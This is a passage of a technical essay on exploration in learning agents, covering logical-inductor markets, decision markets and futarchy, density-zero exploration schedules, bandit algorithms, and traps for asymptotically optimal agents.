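| 0.01 | 10 cents | $1 | just under 5 cents |
| 0.001 | 1 cent | $10 | just under half a cent |

At a probability of 0.001, an error of one cent in the numerator can make the ten look worthless. An error in the denominator also distorts the estimate. If the true probability is 0.01 and the agent believes it is 0.012, a correct numerator of ten cents gives an estimate of 8.33 dollars instead of ten.

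Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, proves a related result for reasoners who lack the computing power to answer a question exactly, such as someone who has to bet on whether a seven-digit licence plate number is prime using only mental arithmetic. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a mean squared error that is lower by more than a negligible amount. Kosoy shows that dividing an optimal estimator for "both L and M" by an optimal estimator for M gives an optimal estimator for the conditional probability of L given M, provided that the probability of M isn't too small. Multiplying an optimal estimator for M by one for L given M also gives an optimal estimator for "both L and M", with no condition on the probability of M.

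The proviso matters because the errors are averaged over all cases. If an estimator's mean squared error exceeds the optimum by 0.0001, the whole excess may come from the 1 per cent of cases in which M holds, where it averages 0.01. *Musings on Exploration* uses this theorem to argue that estimates are generally worse for rare actions than for common ones, so the problem with untaken actions extends beyond those with probability zero.

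Sampling error grows more slowly than an action's rarity. Suppose a ticket replaces the ten and pays 20 dollars or nothing with equal probability, so its payoff has a mean and standard deviation of 10 dollars. If a rule forces the agent to take the ticket in 1 per cent of 10,000 rounds, it gets about 100 results, and the standard error of their average is 10/√100, or one dollar. An agent that takes the ticket in half the rounds gets 5,000 results and a standard error of 14 cents. Making the action 50 times rarer therefore makes the error only about seven times larger.

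A rare action contributes to the numerator in few rounds, so the numerator varies less. Its standard error is about 1.4 cents when the agent takes the ticket 1 per cent of the time and 8.7 cents when it takes it half the time. Dividing 1.4 cents by 0.01 gives an error of about 1.4 dollars. Dividing by the actual proportion of trials instead of the nominal 1 per cent reduces this to one dollar, because an unusually large number of trials raises both the numerator and the denominator. Sampling error therefore grows in proportion to 1/√p. The full factor of 1/p applies to errors that don't shrink as the action becomes rarer, which may well include errors from a bounded reasoner's approximations.

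The accuracy the agent needs depends on how close the alternatives are in value. With a standard error of one dollar, the ticket's average is five standard errors above the value of the five-dollar bill, so 100 trials are more than enough. If the alternative were worth a guaranteed 9.50 dollars, 100 trials would be nearly useless. Reducing the standard error to 25 cents would take 1,600 trials, or 160,000 rounds.

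### Decision markets and weighted bets

In Garrabrant's market, the rich trader can keep a false belief about the ten because no one collects on bets about it. Cancelled bets can also give human bettors who know the truth a reason to lie. This problem arises in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson described in 1999. Forecasters bet on what each option would bring, a decision-maker chooses an option based on the final forecasts, and the organiser cancels the bets on the others. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that moving the price of an option that no one chooses costs the manipulator nothing. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that experts can profit from doing so.

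A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability she stated and the outcome. It is strictly proper if she expects to earn more by stating her true belief than by stating anything else. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast r that a project will succeed scores 1−(1−r)² if it succeeds and 1−r² if it fails. In the market version, each forecaster receives her own score minus that of the forecast she replaced. If she believes the probability is b and replaces a forecast of q with r, her expected payment is (b−q)² − (b−r)², which is greatest when r = b.

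Suppose a company must choose between products A and B, and scores are paid at 100 dollars per point. The current forecasts of success are 0.75 for A and 0.10 for B, but an expert believes the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60. The company always picks the product with the higher forecast. If she reports honestly, it picks A, and she expects to earn 25 cents for her small correction. If she instead reports 0.59 for A and 0.60 for B, the company picks B, which she believes is the worse product. The organiser then cancels the bets on A, including her false forecast, and she expects to earn 25 dollars for her large correction to B, 100 times as much as she would for reporting honestly.

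To remove this incentive, the company can choose the product with the higher forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other product 1 per cent of the time, while the organiser divides every payment by the probability of the product chosen. Suppose the expert reports honestly and the company happens to choose B. Her score on B is 0.65 better than the old forecast's if the product succeeds and 0.35 worse if it fails. At 100 dollars a point, dividing by 0.01 gives a payment of 6,500 dollars or a charge of 3,500 dollars. With a 60 per cent chance of success, she expects 2,500 dollars if B is chosen. Because the company chooses B one time in a hundred, this is worth 25 dollars in advance, the same as a bet on B that always settled.

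| | Honest forecasts | A understated at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Product with the higher forecast | A | B |
| Expected payment if that product is always chosen | $0.25 | $25.00 |
| Expected payment with random choice and weighted payments | $25.25 | $20.84 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, say the failure occurs because the organiser can check only the forecasts for the chosen action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their theorem as saying that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the forecaster then expects the same payoff as in separate strictly proper markets, one for each option. She needn't know the probabilities in advance, as long as she trusts that none is zero.

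The theorem assumes that forecasters can see the current prices. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* describes a setting where people report simultaneously, without knowing what the others will say. Each person is then unsure what the decision will be, and under certain conditions this can replace deliberate randomness, even though the decision rule is deterministic. This uncertainty resembles the natural uncertainty that the critic of exploration hoped to rely on, but it comes from not knowing other people's reports, so an agent that predicts its own choice can't count on it.

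Weighted payments are risky for whoever has to make them. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that transfers the market creator's risk to a third party. The decision-maker must also sometimes carry out an option that is forecast to be worse. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to forecast an observable proxy for an option's consequences. Their forecasts can be scored whichever option is chosen, but this helps only when a suitable proxy exists.

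The weights repair incentives without adding information. A company that tries product B once in a hundred decisions still sees only one result, however much it pays for that result. If traders had to be able to cover their losses, the weights also wouldn't speed up the correction of Garrabrant's rich trader. A contract that pays 100 times as much ties up 100 times as much money, so a trader who risks 1 per cent of its wealth per round can hold only a hundredth as many contracts, and the same amount of wealth changes hands at each trial.

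### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson has proposed that governments and companies use decision markets to choose policies, which he calls futarchy. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the idea fails because conditional prices show what tends to accompany a decision rather than what the decision would cause. For example, if a company's chair fires its chief executive, this may reveal that she is hostile to him and will harm the company in other ways. The share price conditional on the firing would then be low even if the firing itself helped the company. Dynomight credits the 2015 forum post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* with an early general statement of the problem.

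Dynomight argues that the difficulty remains even when the prices make the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B either always lands heads (probability 59 per cent) or always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar on heads. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other. A trader who expects someone to find out which kind of coin B is before the close should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back; otherwise she will collect a dollar.

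Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market and arranged to reveal B's nature 24 hours before trading closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B rose to about 90 per cent. The newsletter objects that the set-up is artificial, since real decisions rarely come with exactly known odds and a scheduled reveal. The experiment does confirm that traders respond to the refund as Dynomight predicted. It produced no bad decision, because everyone knew what B was by the time trading closed.

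Dynomight also proves that no schedule of payouts can fix the problem as long as the organiser refunds all bets when the price ends below some threshold. Two sets of beliefs can agree about everything that happens when the bets stand but disagree about the option's value when the bets are refunded. Both imply the same expected payout for every bet, so a trader bids the same under either, although the option's overall expected value differs. Refunds give Garrabrant's rich trader this same freedom. The proof depends on the refund being certain below the threshold, so it doesn't apply if the organiser sometimes carries out the low-priced option anyway.

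The commenter So8res replied that the argument works only for bids that don't decide the outcome. Suppose a trader believes a coin has a 40 per cent chance of heads and, five minutes before the close, accidentally pushes its price from 40 to 51 cents, above the threshold for flipping it. She should sell rather than conclude that someone knows something good about the coin. So8res concluded that the highest price can still mark the best option, but conceded that prices are unreliable estimates for options unlikely to win.

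Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He accepts that prices can mislead right up to the decision if its timing is uncertain, as in a second example from Dynomight. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that B's nature becomes public. Suppose B trades above A until one of these happens. In half of cases the market closes first, and the organiser flips B without knowing what it is. In the other half the news comes first, and the organiser flips B only if it is the heads coin. Out of 100 cases, B is flipped in 79.5 and pays in 59, so a contract on it is worth about 74 cents. B would beat even a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. So8res's advice doesn't help here, because the trader who pushes B into the lead can't tell whether the decision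 is about to be made.

Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside information trade, to announce the moment of decision, and, if that moment is uncertain, to include "wait" among the options at each step. He also agrees that random decisions solve the problem. In *Decision Selection Bias* he imagines an organiser who rolls two dice and lets a coin toss settle the policy if both show one. Traders look only at the prices of contracts that pay in those cases. For Dynomight's coins, such contracts would be worth 60 cents for A and 59 cents for B before the news, because the toss doesn't depend on anything people learn later. These prices rank the coins correctly, but each option is picked this way only once in 72 decisions on average, and its contracts are refunded the rest of the time.

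Because random policy changes are expensive, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the changes that the market would have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates for the status quo, though not for the changes themselves. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. If a market accepts 20 of 100 proposals and randomly rejects one of those, a price conditional on rejection averages over 81 cases, 80 of which were rejected on their merits.

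Randomisation thus removes the dependence between the decision and what people know, provided the bets settle only on the random decisions or are properly weighted. It can't make badly informed traders accurate, and it works only if the organiser will carry out an option everyone expects to be worse.

### Bounded inductive rationality

All these schemes try options without regard to whether anyone recommends them. The standard that Oesterheld and colleagues propose instead bases trials on promised rewards. Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t, r_t the reward it receives, between 0 and 1, and h_t the reward that a hypothesis promises for the option it recommends. The agent rejects the hypothesis in any round in which h_t exceeds e_t. In these terms, the two parts of the standard are:

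1. The average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds has no positive limit: for any margin, however small, it eventually stays below that margin.
2. For every hypothesis in a given class, the agent either rejects it only finitely often, or has a set of test rounds, in which it took the recommended option, such that the sum of r_t − h_t over the tests so far tends to minus infinity along the rounds of rejection.

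Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent exists by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and estimate, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n for hypothesis i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is permanently excluded, while the total allowance per round tends to zero.

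A single trial can be enough in the example of the two bills, with rewards again in units of 20 dollars. Suppose the hypothesis "take the five and get 0.25" has been winning the auction. "Take the ten and get 0.5" has no wealth at first, but wins as soon as its allowance lets it bid more than 0.25. It then receives 0.5, so it can bid the full 0.5 in the next round. From then on it breaks even, so it keeps winning. Blind exploration needed 68 trials to correct the false price in the earlier example because a rich trader was betting against the truth, but no hypothesis in the auction can profit from understating the ten's value.

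But the wait before that trial can be long. With the allowance above, the correct hypothesis wins after two rounds if it is second on the list, after about 290 if it is fifth, and after about 40 billion if it is tenth. A rule that forces each bill 1 per cent of the time tries the ten within the first few hundred rounds, whatever the hypotheses are.

Testing false promises costs less per round as time goes on. If the correct hypothesis is first on the list, the total allowance limits the agent's loss to about 330 dollars over 10,000 rounds and 480 dollars over a million, compared with always taking the ten. Exploring at a constant total rate of 2 per cent would cost 500 dollars and 50,000 dollars over the same periods. A random rule could also cost less by exploring less often over time.

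The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. With enough computing time, the agent has several guarantees in the limit. If a fast program can identify an option that pays at least some known amount, the agent earns at least that much on average. If an option's payoffs cannot be distinguished from random by any program of comparable speed, the agent's average reward is at least their mean.

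The first guarantee covers cases in which the agent's own choice affects the payoffs. In one example, the agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if its program chooses the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs and picked the higher one would contradict itself. The inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

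These guarantees cover the agent's reward, not its estimates for every action. The agent may never try an option that no hypothesis rates highly, so it may never learn that option's value. Blind trials provide this information, which might be useful for other purposes.

The tests also don't have to be representative. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can settle into cooperation. In their construction, each agent tests the hypothesis "defect and get 3" only in rounds in which the other defects too. Every test yields 1, so the hypothesis fails and cooperation continues. An agent that defected at independent random moments against a partner that usually cooperated would mostly receive 3, and so would come to rate defection highly.

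Random trials could be added to the standard, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require them. They object in particular to theories that use randomness to minimise regret, the difference between the best available reward and the reward received. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent certain to take the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent certain to take the second has zero regret but earns only 0.25, a third as much. They still conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build an agent that meets their standard.

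## How quickly exploration can be reduced

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps taking bad actions long after it has learned which ones they are. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with ε-exploration. With ε at 0.02, exploring between the two bills costs an average of five cents per round, and this cost is the same in the millionth round as in the first. The natural remedy is to let the probability of exploring, ε_n, fall as the round number n rises.

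Such a schedule has to meet two demands. It must produce enough trials that no trader can discourage a good action for ever, so the trials can never stop. It must also produce so few that the average loss from exploring tends to zero, which happens if ε_n itself tends to zero. (If one of the actions is a trap, whose loss can never be made good, endless trials are fatal at any rate.)

Suppose for now that the agent explores in round n with probability ε_n, independently of the other rounds. The expected number of exploration rounds is then ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3 + ..., and with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely often if this sum is infinite and only finitely often if it is finite.

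| Schedule | Does ε_n tend to zero? | Is the sum infinite? | Expected exploration rounds in the first 10,000 | In the first million | In rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | Yes | 200 | 20,000 | No limit |
| 1/√n | Yes | Yes | 199 | 1,999 | 2.4 |
| 1/n | Yes | Yes | 9.8 | 14.4 | 1 |
| 2^−n | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

A rate of 1/n appears to avoid both the large losses of the constant rate and the early end of exploration under 2^−n, because its sum grows without limit but only about as fast as the logarithm of n. Over a million rounds, an agent that otherwise takes the ten would lose about 36 dollars by exploring at this rate, compared with 50,000 dollars at the constant rate.

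Those savings assume that the estimates are right to begin with. In the simple market described earlier, it took 68 forced trials of the ten to overcome the rich trader's false price, or about 6,800 rounds at the constant rate. At a rate of 1/√n, the expected number of such trials reaches 68 after about 4,700 rounds. A rate of 1/n passes both tests in the limit but explores far too little. The expected number reaches 68 only after about 10^59 rounds, and the agent loses five dollars in nearly every round until the false price is overcome.

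### A trader that bets only in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on

The last column of the table shows a worse problem. A logical inductor must be able to price the ten differently in different rounds, since the bill might really be a forgery in some of them. This lets a rich trader confine its false price to a few rounds.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, and the rich trader bets against the ten only when n is a power of two. The agent explores in round 2^k with probability 2^−k, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the trader can expect to bet in one exploration round in total. Half of all exploration rounds force the agent to take the five, and the trader loses no money in those. There is therefore a 58 per cent chance that the agent is never forced to take the ten in a round when the trader bets. Even if this happens a few times, a trader with enough money can absorb the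 losses and keep holding the price down.

If every round matters equally, the agent loses little. Only 13 of the first 10,000 rounds are powers of two from 2 on, so taking the five instead of the ten in all of them costs the agent 65 dollars, and its average loss per round still tends to zero. The attack does serious harm when the chosen rounds matter more than the others. Suppose each bill in round n is worth n times its face value whenever n is a power of two. By round 1,024 the agent has lost 10,230 dollars in those ten rounds, slightly more than the 10,140 dollars it can earn in all the others.

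A slower schedule doesn't help, because the trader can choose a sparser set of rounds. Against a rate of 1/log₂ n, it can bet in rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the agent explores with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities again sum to 1. The same method works against any rate that tends to zero and that the trader can compute in time. The trader bets once after the rate has fallen to 1/2, once more after it has fallen to 1/4, and so on.

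### Giving every simple set of rounds its own trials

Garrabrant's solution, which another researcher described in a 2017 forum post, is to strengthen the requirement for enough trials. The agent must explore infinitely often within every infinite set of rounds that an efficient trader could pick out.

Call a set of rounds efficiently computable if some program can decide whether round n belongs to it in time polynomial in n. Each such set has a program and there are only countably many programs, so one can give every set X a positive weight p(X) in such a way that the weights add up to 1. To keep the weights computable, the construction assigns them to programs that provably run in polynomial time. The agent then explores in round n with probability

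ε_n = the sum of p(X)/k over all sets X that contain n,

where n is the k-th element of X. For example, let the set of all rounds have weight 1/2 and the powers of two from 2 on have weight 1/4.

| | Round 1,000 | Round 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Position among all rounds | 1,000th | 1,024th |
| Contribution at weight 1/2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Position among the powers of two | not a member | 10th |
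| Contribution at weight 1/4 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Probability of exploring from these two sets | 0.05% | 2.55% |

Other sets hold the remaining quarter of the weight and may add to either total. If we count only these two sets, the agent is about 51 times as likely to explore in round 1,024 as in round 1,000.

Within any set X, the expected number of exploration rounds is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite, so the trader that bets only on powers of two keeps meeting exploration rounds. The probability of exploring, ε_n, still tends to zero. Some finite collection of sets carries at least 99 per cent of the weight. As n grows, its position in each of those sets rises without limit, so their combined contribution eventually stays below 0.01. The remaining sets together never contribute more than 0.01, so ε_n eventually stays below 0.02. The same argument works for any positive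 bound. This is called density-zero exploration because exploration never stops but takes up a vanishing share of the rounds.

The 2017 version covers sets of rounds that a fast program can list from the round number alone, but traders can also choose their rounds by looking at prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define traders' strategies as taking the prices as inputs, so a trader doesn't have to compute them. A trader could bet against the ten only when the price of some other sentence is above one half, and there may be no fast program that lists those rounds. Price-dependent selections form a larger class than efficiently computable ones, so a complete schedule should also give weight to them. The agent can do this because it already reads the prices. These selections may include only part of a round, so the schedule has to use the total amount selected so far instead of the position k.

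The guarantee can be extremely weak for a particular set. If a complicated set has a weight of one in a million, the number of its rounds needed for its own term to produce one expected exploration round has more than 430,000 digits. The argument does not require the factor 1/k. With 1/√k instead, ε_n still tends to zero and the sum over every set is still infinite, but the same set would need only about 250 billion of its rounds. The agent would also explore more everywhere else.

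### Three traders who prevent every trial

Garrabrant's agents explore when the market's probability for an action falls below a threshold, rather than at random. Because traders set that probability, this gives them another way to interfere.

In *What would I do?*, the transcript of a short talk on algorithms that predict themselves, Garrabrant (2020) mentioned that an agent could explore less and less often. One reader supposed that any positive exploration probability ε would work, since it rules out conditioning on a falsehood. Another asked whether ε could be 1/2^n, and how fast it could shrink in general. Garrabrant replied that 1/2^n fails and that, surprisingly, so does every quickly computable rate that tends to zero.

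In Garrabrant's example, an agent goes left or right. On day n, it goes left if the market's probability that it will do so is below a threshold of 1/n, and otherwise compares its estimates for the two directions. Three traders act together on a sparse series of days, which Garrabrant defines with a fast-growing function. Days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are sparse enough to show the idea.

A rich trader holds the estimate for going left at zero. A partner buys shares in "the agent goes left" until the price is slightly above 1/n, so the exploration clause doesn't apply. Another partner pushes the estimate for going right slightly above zero, so the comparison favours right and the agent goes right on each of these days.

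The rich trader never loses money, because its bets are conditional on the agent going left. The partner who buys shares in "the agent goes left" loses the full price of every share, but the price is tiny. Suppose other traders with 100 dollars between them know that the agent will go right and sell as many shares as they can cover. On day 10 each share sells for about ten cents and the sellers must put up the other 90, so they can sell about 111 shares, and the buyer loses about 11 dollars. The buyer loses about 1.12 dollars on day 100, about 11 cents on day 1,000, and about 12 dollars over all time. The partner who supports the estimate for going right also has limited losses, because it never pays more than a tiny price. The three can therefore carry on indefinitely.

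Here the agent never goes left on the chosen days, whereas an agent that tosses a coin might still give a trader on a sparse set one or two trials. The theorem that guaranteed trials at a constant threshold doesn't rule out a complete absence of trials on these days, because a frequency of zero is consistent with prices that tend to zero.

The density-zero schedule makes the scheme too expensive. Let p be the weight of the set of days on which the three traders act. On the k-th of those days the threshold is at least p/k, so a partner who buys one share on each of them to keep the clause from applying pays at least p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). This sum grows without bound, so the partner eventually runs out of money. That can take a long time. With a weight of 1/4, the payments required by this set's term alone reach ten dollars only after about 10^17 purchases.

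This schedule also tends to zero, but it is consistent with Garrabrant's claim that no quickly computable rate works, because it is computable but not quickly computable. If a fast program could compute it, a trader could use the recipe above to pick a set of rounds over which ε_n added up to at most 1. That set would be efficiently computable, so it would have a positive weight and its total would be infinite, which is a contradiction. Evaluating the schedule requires running polynomial-time programs with no common bound on how long they take, which the agent has time to do but the traders don't.

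### When results arrive late

The argument that the partner must run out of money depends on another trader taking the other side of its trades. If the agent never explored on the chosen days, a trader could sell one share in "the agent explores" on each of them, never pay out, and collect an unlimited sum. A logical inductor rules out such profits, so the agent must explore. A 2018 forum post pointed out that this argument has a gap when information about whether the agent explored reaches the market only much later.

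The seller can't know that its shares will turn out worthless unless it already knows the agent won't explore. Until the deductive process settles a share, the seller might still owe a dollar on it. If it sells at prices of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then after 1,000 sales it has collected about 7.49 dollars and could owe 1,000. Because its possible losses grow without limit, the seller doesn't count as exploiting the market, even if every share eventually turns out worthless.

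The trader could instead wait for each share to settle before selling the next. This limits its risk to a dollar, but it may have to skip most of the chosen days. If the delays let it sell only on the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and so on of those days, it collects at most a dollar in total. Many other proofs about logical inductors tolerate long waits because the trader gains at least some fixed amount per trade, so its total gain still grows without limit. Here the gain from each trade shrinks, so delays can reduce the total from infinite to finite.

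The post's author still expected exploration to occur infinitely often, and later withdrew the difficulty as not very relevant, provided that some series of rounds is spread out enough for each result to arrive by about the time of the next round. Formally, there must be a function f, with f(n) greater than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n), such that the result of round f(n) always arrives within a fixed multiple of f(n+1) days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this condition good feedback, and their stronger theorem about widely spaced days relies on it.

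The condition helps because the density-zero schedule covers the spread-out rounds separately. Let A be the set of rounds on which a trader holds a false price, and let B be a subset of A with good feedback. B has its own weight p(B), so the threshold on its j-th round is at least p(B)/j, however late that round comes in A. If the agent never explores in B, a seller who trades only there can limit its unsettled sales and still earn an unlimited sum. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often in B, and hence in A. A single schedule of 1/k on A wouldn't support this argument.

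If the agent is a program that always halts, every efficiently computable set A contains such a subset B. The first member of B can be any round in A. If the agent's program takes n steps to run for that round, the next member of B is the first round in A after n days have passed, and each later member is chosen the same way. If the program is slow, B will be extremely sparse, and the proof guarantees only the trials in B.

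### Why 1/n is enough for slot machines

Bandit algorithms can use a decaying rate without any of these precautions. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) consider K slot machines that pay between 0 and 1, each with a fixed but unknown average payout. Their ε-greedy rule plays a random machine with probability ε and otherwise the one with the best average so far. Its regret is the total expected shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. If ε is constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

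They then let the probability of exploring fall as

ε_n = cK/(d²n),

with ε_n equal to 1 in the early rounds where this formula would exceed 1. Here c is a constant, and d is a positive number no larger than the difference between the best machine's average and the second best's. If c is greater than 5, the probability of playing any given inferior machine in round n is at most about c/(d²n), so regret grows only with the logarithm of n. Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, no rule can achieve slower growth.

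In one of the paper's test problems, two machines pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6, so d can be 0.3. With c = 6, the rule explores in every round up to about round 133, and in each later round n with probability 133/n. The expected number of explorations is 709 in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,323 in the first million, compared with 200 and 20,000 at a constant 2 per cent. For machines that pay with probability 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is a third as large, and the rule explores at nine times the rate once it no longer explores in every round. This is because the number of trials needed to tell two averages apart is proportional to 1/d².

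Using the rule therefore requires some advance knowledge of the answer. In experiments of 100,000 rounds, Auer and colleagues found that a well-tuned version almost always did best, but no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven of their test problems. When c was too small, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and when it was too large, regret grew logarithmically but steeply. The rule also did worse on some problems with ten machines, because it tries all the inferior machines equally often.

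The attack on rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on wouldn't work against the bandit algorithm, which keeps one average per machine. A trial in round 1,000 improves the estimate the algorithm will use in round 1,024, so no one can maintain a separate false estimate for the powers of two. This assumes that a machine's expected payment stays the same whatever it has paid before. If a machine paid less in power-of-two rounds, the single average would be wrong for those rounds, and the theorem wouldn't apply. A logical inductor can learn such differences between rounds, which is also why it needs trials in so many different sets of rounds.

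*Musings on Exploration* compares density-zero exploration to a different bandit algorithm, which tries rarely chosen actions at a roughly logarithmic rate. The post is right about the total number of trials if the agent explores at a rate like 1/n, but the comparison leaves out how the trials must be distributed over sets of rounds.

Bandit trials don't have to be unpredictable either. Another rule that Auer and colleagues analyse, UCB1, involves no randomness. After n plays in total, it adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) to the average payment from each machine, where m is the number of times it has played that machine, and then plays the machine with the highest total. While a machine goes unplayed, its bonus slowly rises until the rule tries it again. Regret grows logarithmically, and the rule doesn't need to know d. Anyone who knew the past payments could predict when the next trial would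 come, but this does no harm because the machines' payments, unlike the rich trader's bets, don't depend on anyone's predictions.

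## Exploration when a mistake cannot be undone

Trying a bad slot machine wastes only one round, so a bandit algorithm can keep trying it. Other mistakes ruin every later round too. *Musings on Exploration*, by Alex Appel (Diffractor), gives three examples: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that tries such a trap may learn what the trap does, but can't use that knowledge.

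Suppose exploration forces the agent to take the trap with probability p_n in round n, independently of other rounds, and the agent never takes it by choice. The probability that it gets through N rounds is

(1−p_1)(1−p_2)...(1−p_N) ≤ e^−(p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_N),

because 1−x is never greater than e^−x. If the sum of the p_n grows without limit, the right-hand side tends to zero and the agent enters the trap with probability 1. If the sum is finite and no p_n equals 1, the agent has a positive chance of avoiding the trap for ever.

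If an agent has four actions, one of them a trap, and explores with a constant ε of 0.02, it takes the trap with probability 0.005 per round. The table compares this with two declining schedules.

| Probability of the trap in round n | Sum over all rounds | Survives 1,000 rounds | Survives a million rounds | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Infinite | 0.67% | Practically 0 | 0 |
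| 1/(2n) | Infinite | 1.8% | 0.06% | 0 |
| 1/(2n²) | 0.82 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Under the 1/(2n) schedule, the agent faces its largest risk in the first round, when it has an even chance of entering the trap. After that, each hundredfold increase in the number of rounds divides its chance of survival by about ten.

Only the last schedule gives the agent any chance of surviving indefinitely, but it no longer ensures that the agent tries every action, which was the purpose of exploration. The agent has a 36 per cent chance of never trying the trap, and if it tries a good action at the same rate, it has the same chance of never trying that action. Starting the schedule at round 100 raises both chances to 99.5 per cent. Density-zero exploration does not solve the problem, because it tries every action infinitely often and a single trial of the trap is fatal.

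The danger is smaller if the agents A_1, A_2, ... are separate programs that learn from one another's results. A commenter on Appel's post pointed out that each agent would then have some chance of making an irreversible mistake while exploring, but only a few would make one. If the chance is 0.005 per agent, about five agents in a thousand would do so. This limits the damage from an action like overwriting one's own code, which ruins only the agent that tries it, but not from launching a nuclear arsenal, unless the agent that launches it exists only in a simulation.

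### Why one-round utilities leave traps out

The logical-inductor agents described so far receive a separate utility in each round. Appel argues that this makes it impossible to study traps, because a trap does its damage in later rounds.

A third bill might pay 11 dollars and make every later bill worthless. A market that correctly priced the current round's utility would value this bill at 11 dollars, so the agent would take it deliberately in the first round. Over 100 rounds, the agent would earn 11 dollars instead of 1,000, even though all its estimates were correct. To represent the loss, the agent needs a single utility that covers all the rounds. Contracts on that utility would settle only when the later rewards were known, so a forced trial would correct a false price much more slowly.

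Most work on traps therefore comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a reward at each step and tries to collect a high total over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

### Agents that must do well in every environment

Without some further assumption, no agent can both find every good action and avoid every trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example with two actions, *a* and *b*, and two possible environments. In the first, *a* pays 1 in every round and *b* leads to a state that pays 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first move. If it chooses *a* first with probability *q*, its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is about 1,000(1−*q*) points in the first environment and 1,000*q* in the second, so it is at least about 500 in one of them.

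Learning theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any state or that someone resets it from time to time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without such assumptions. Its theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined a strong and a weak form of this standard. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's value is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to the same range. Under the strong form, the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position must tend to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment. The weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time.

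Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, the standard does not penalize past mistakes. An agent in a state where it gets a reward of 0 whatever it does counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better from there.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the strong standard will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, provided that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Their general theorem is that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Applied to the agent's destruction, the theorem means that the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops getting such opportunities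 to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing these opportunities incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself.

The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent can press a button at any time, but only ever presses it seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it also stops after seven presses in the second one. At every later step there, it could get a value of 1 by pressing the button again but gets clearly less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other finite number of presses, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. If each press has a 1 per cent risk of destroying the agent,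 its chance of surviving k presses is 0.99^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

For agents that meet only the weak standard, the conclusion applies to opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of rounds. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

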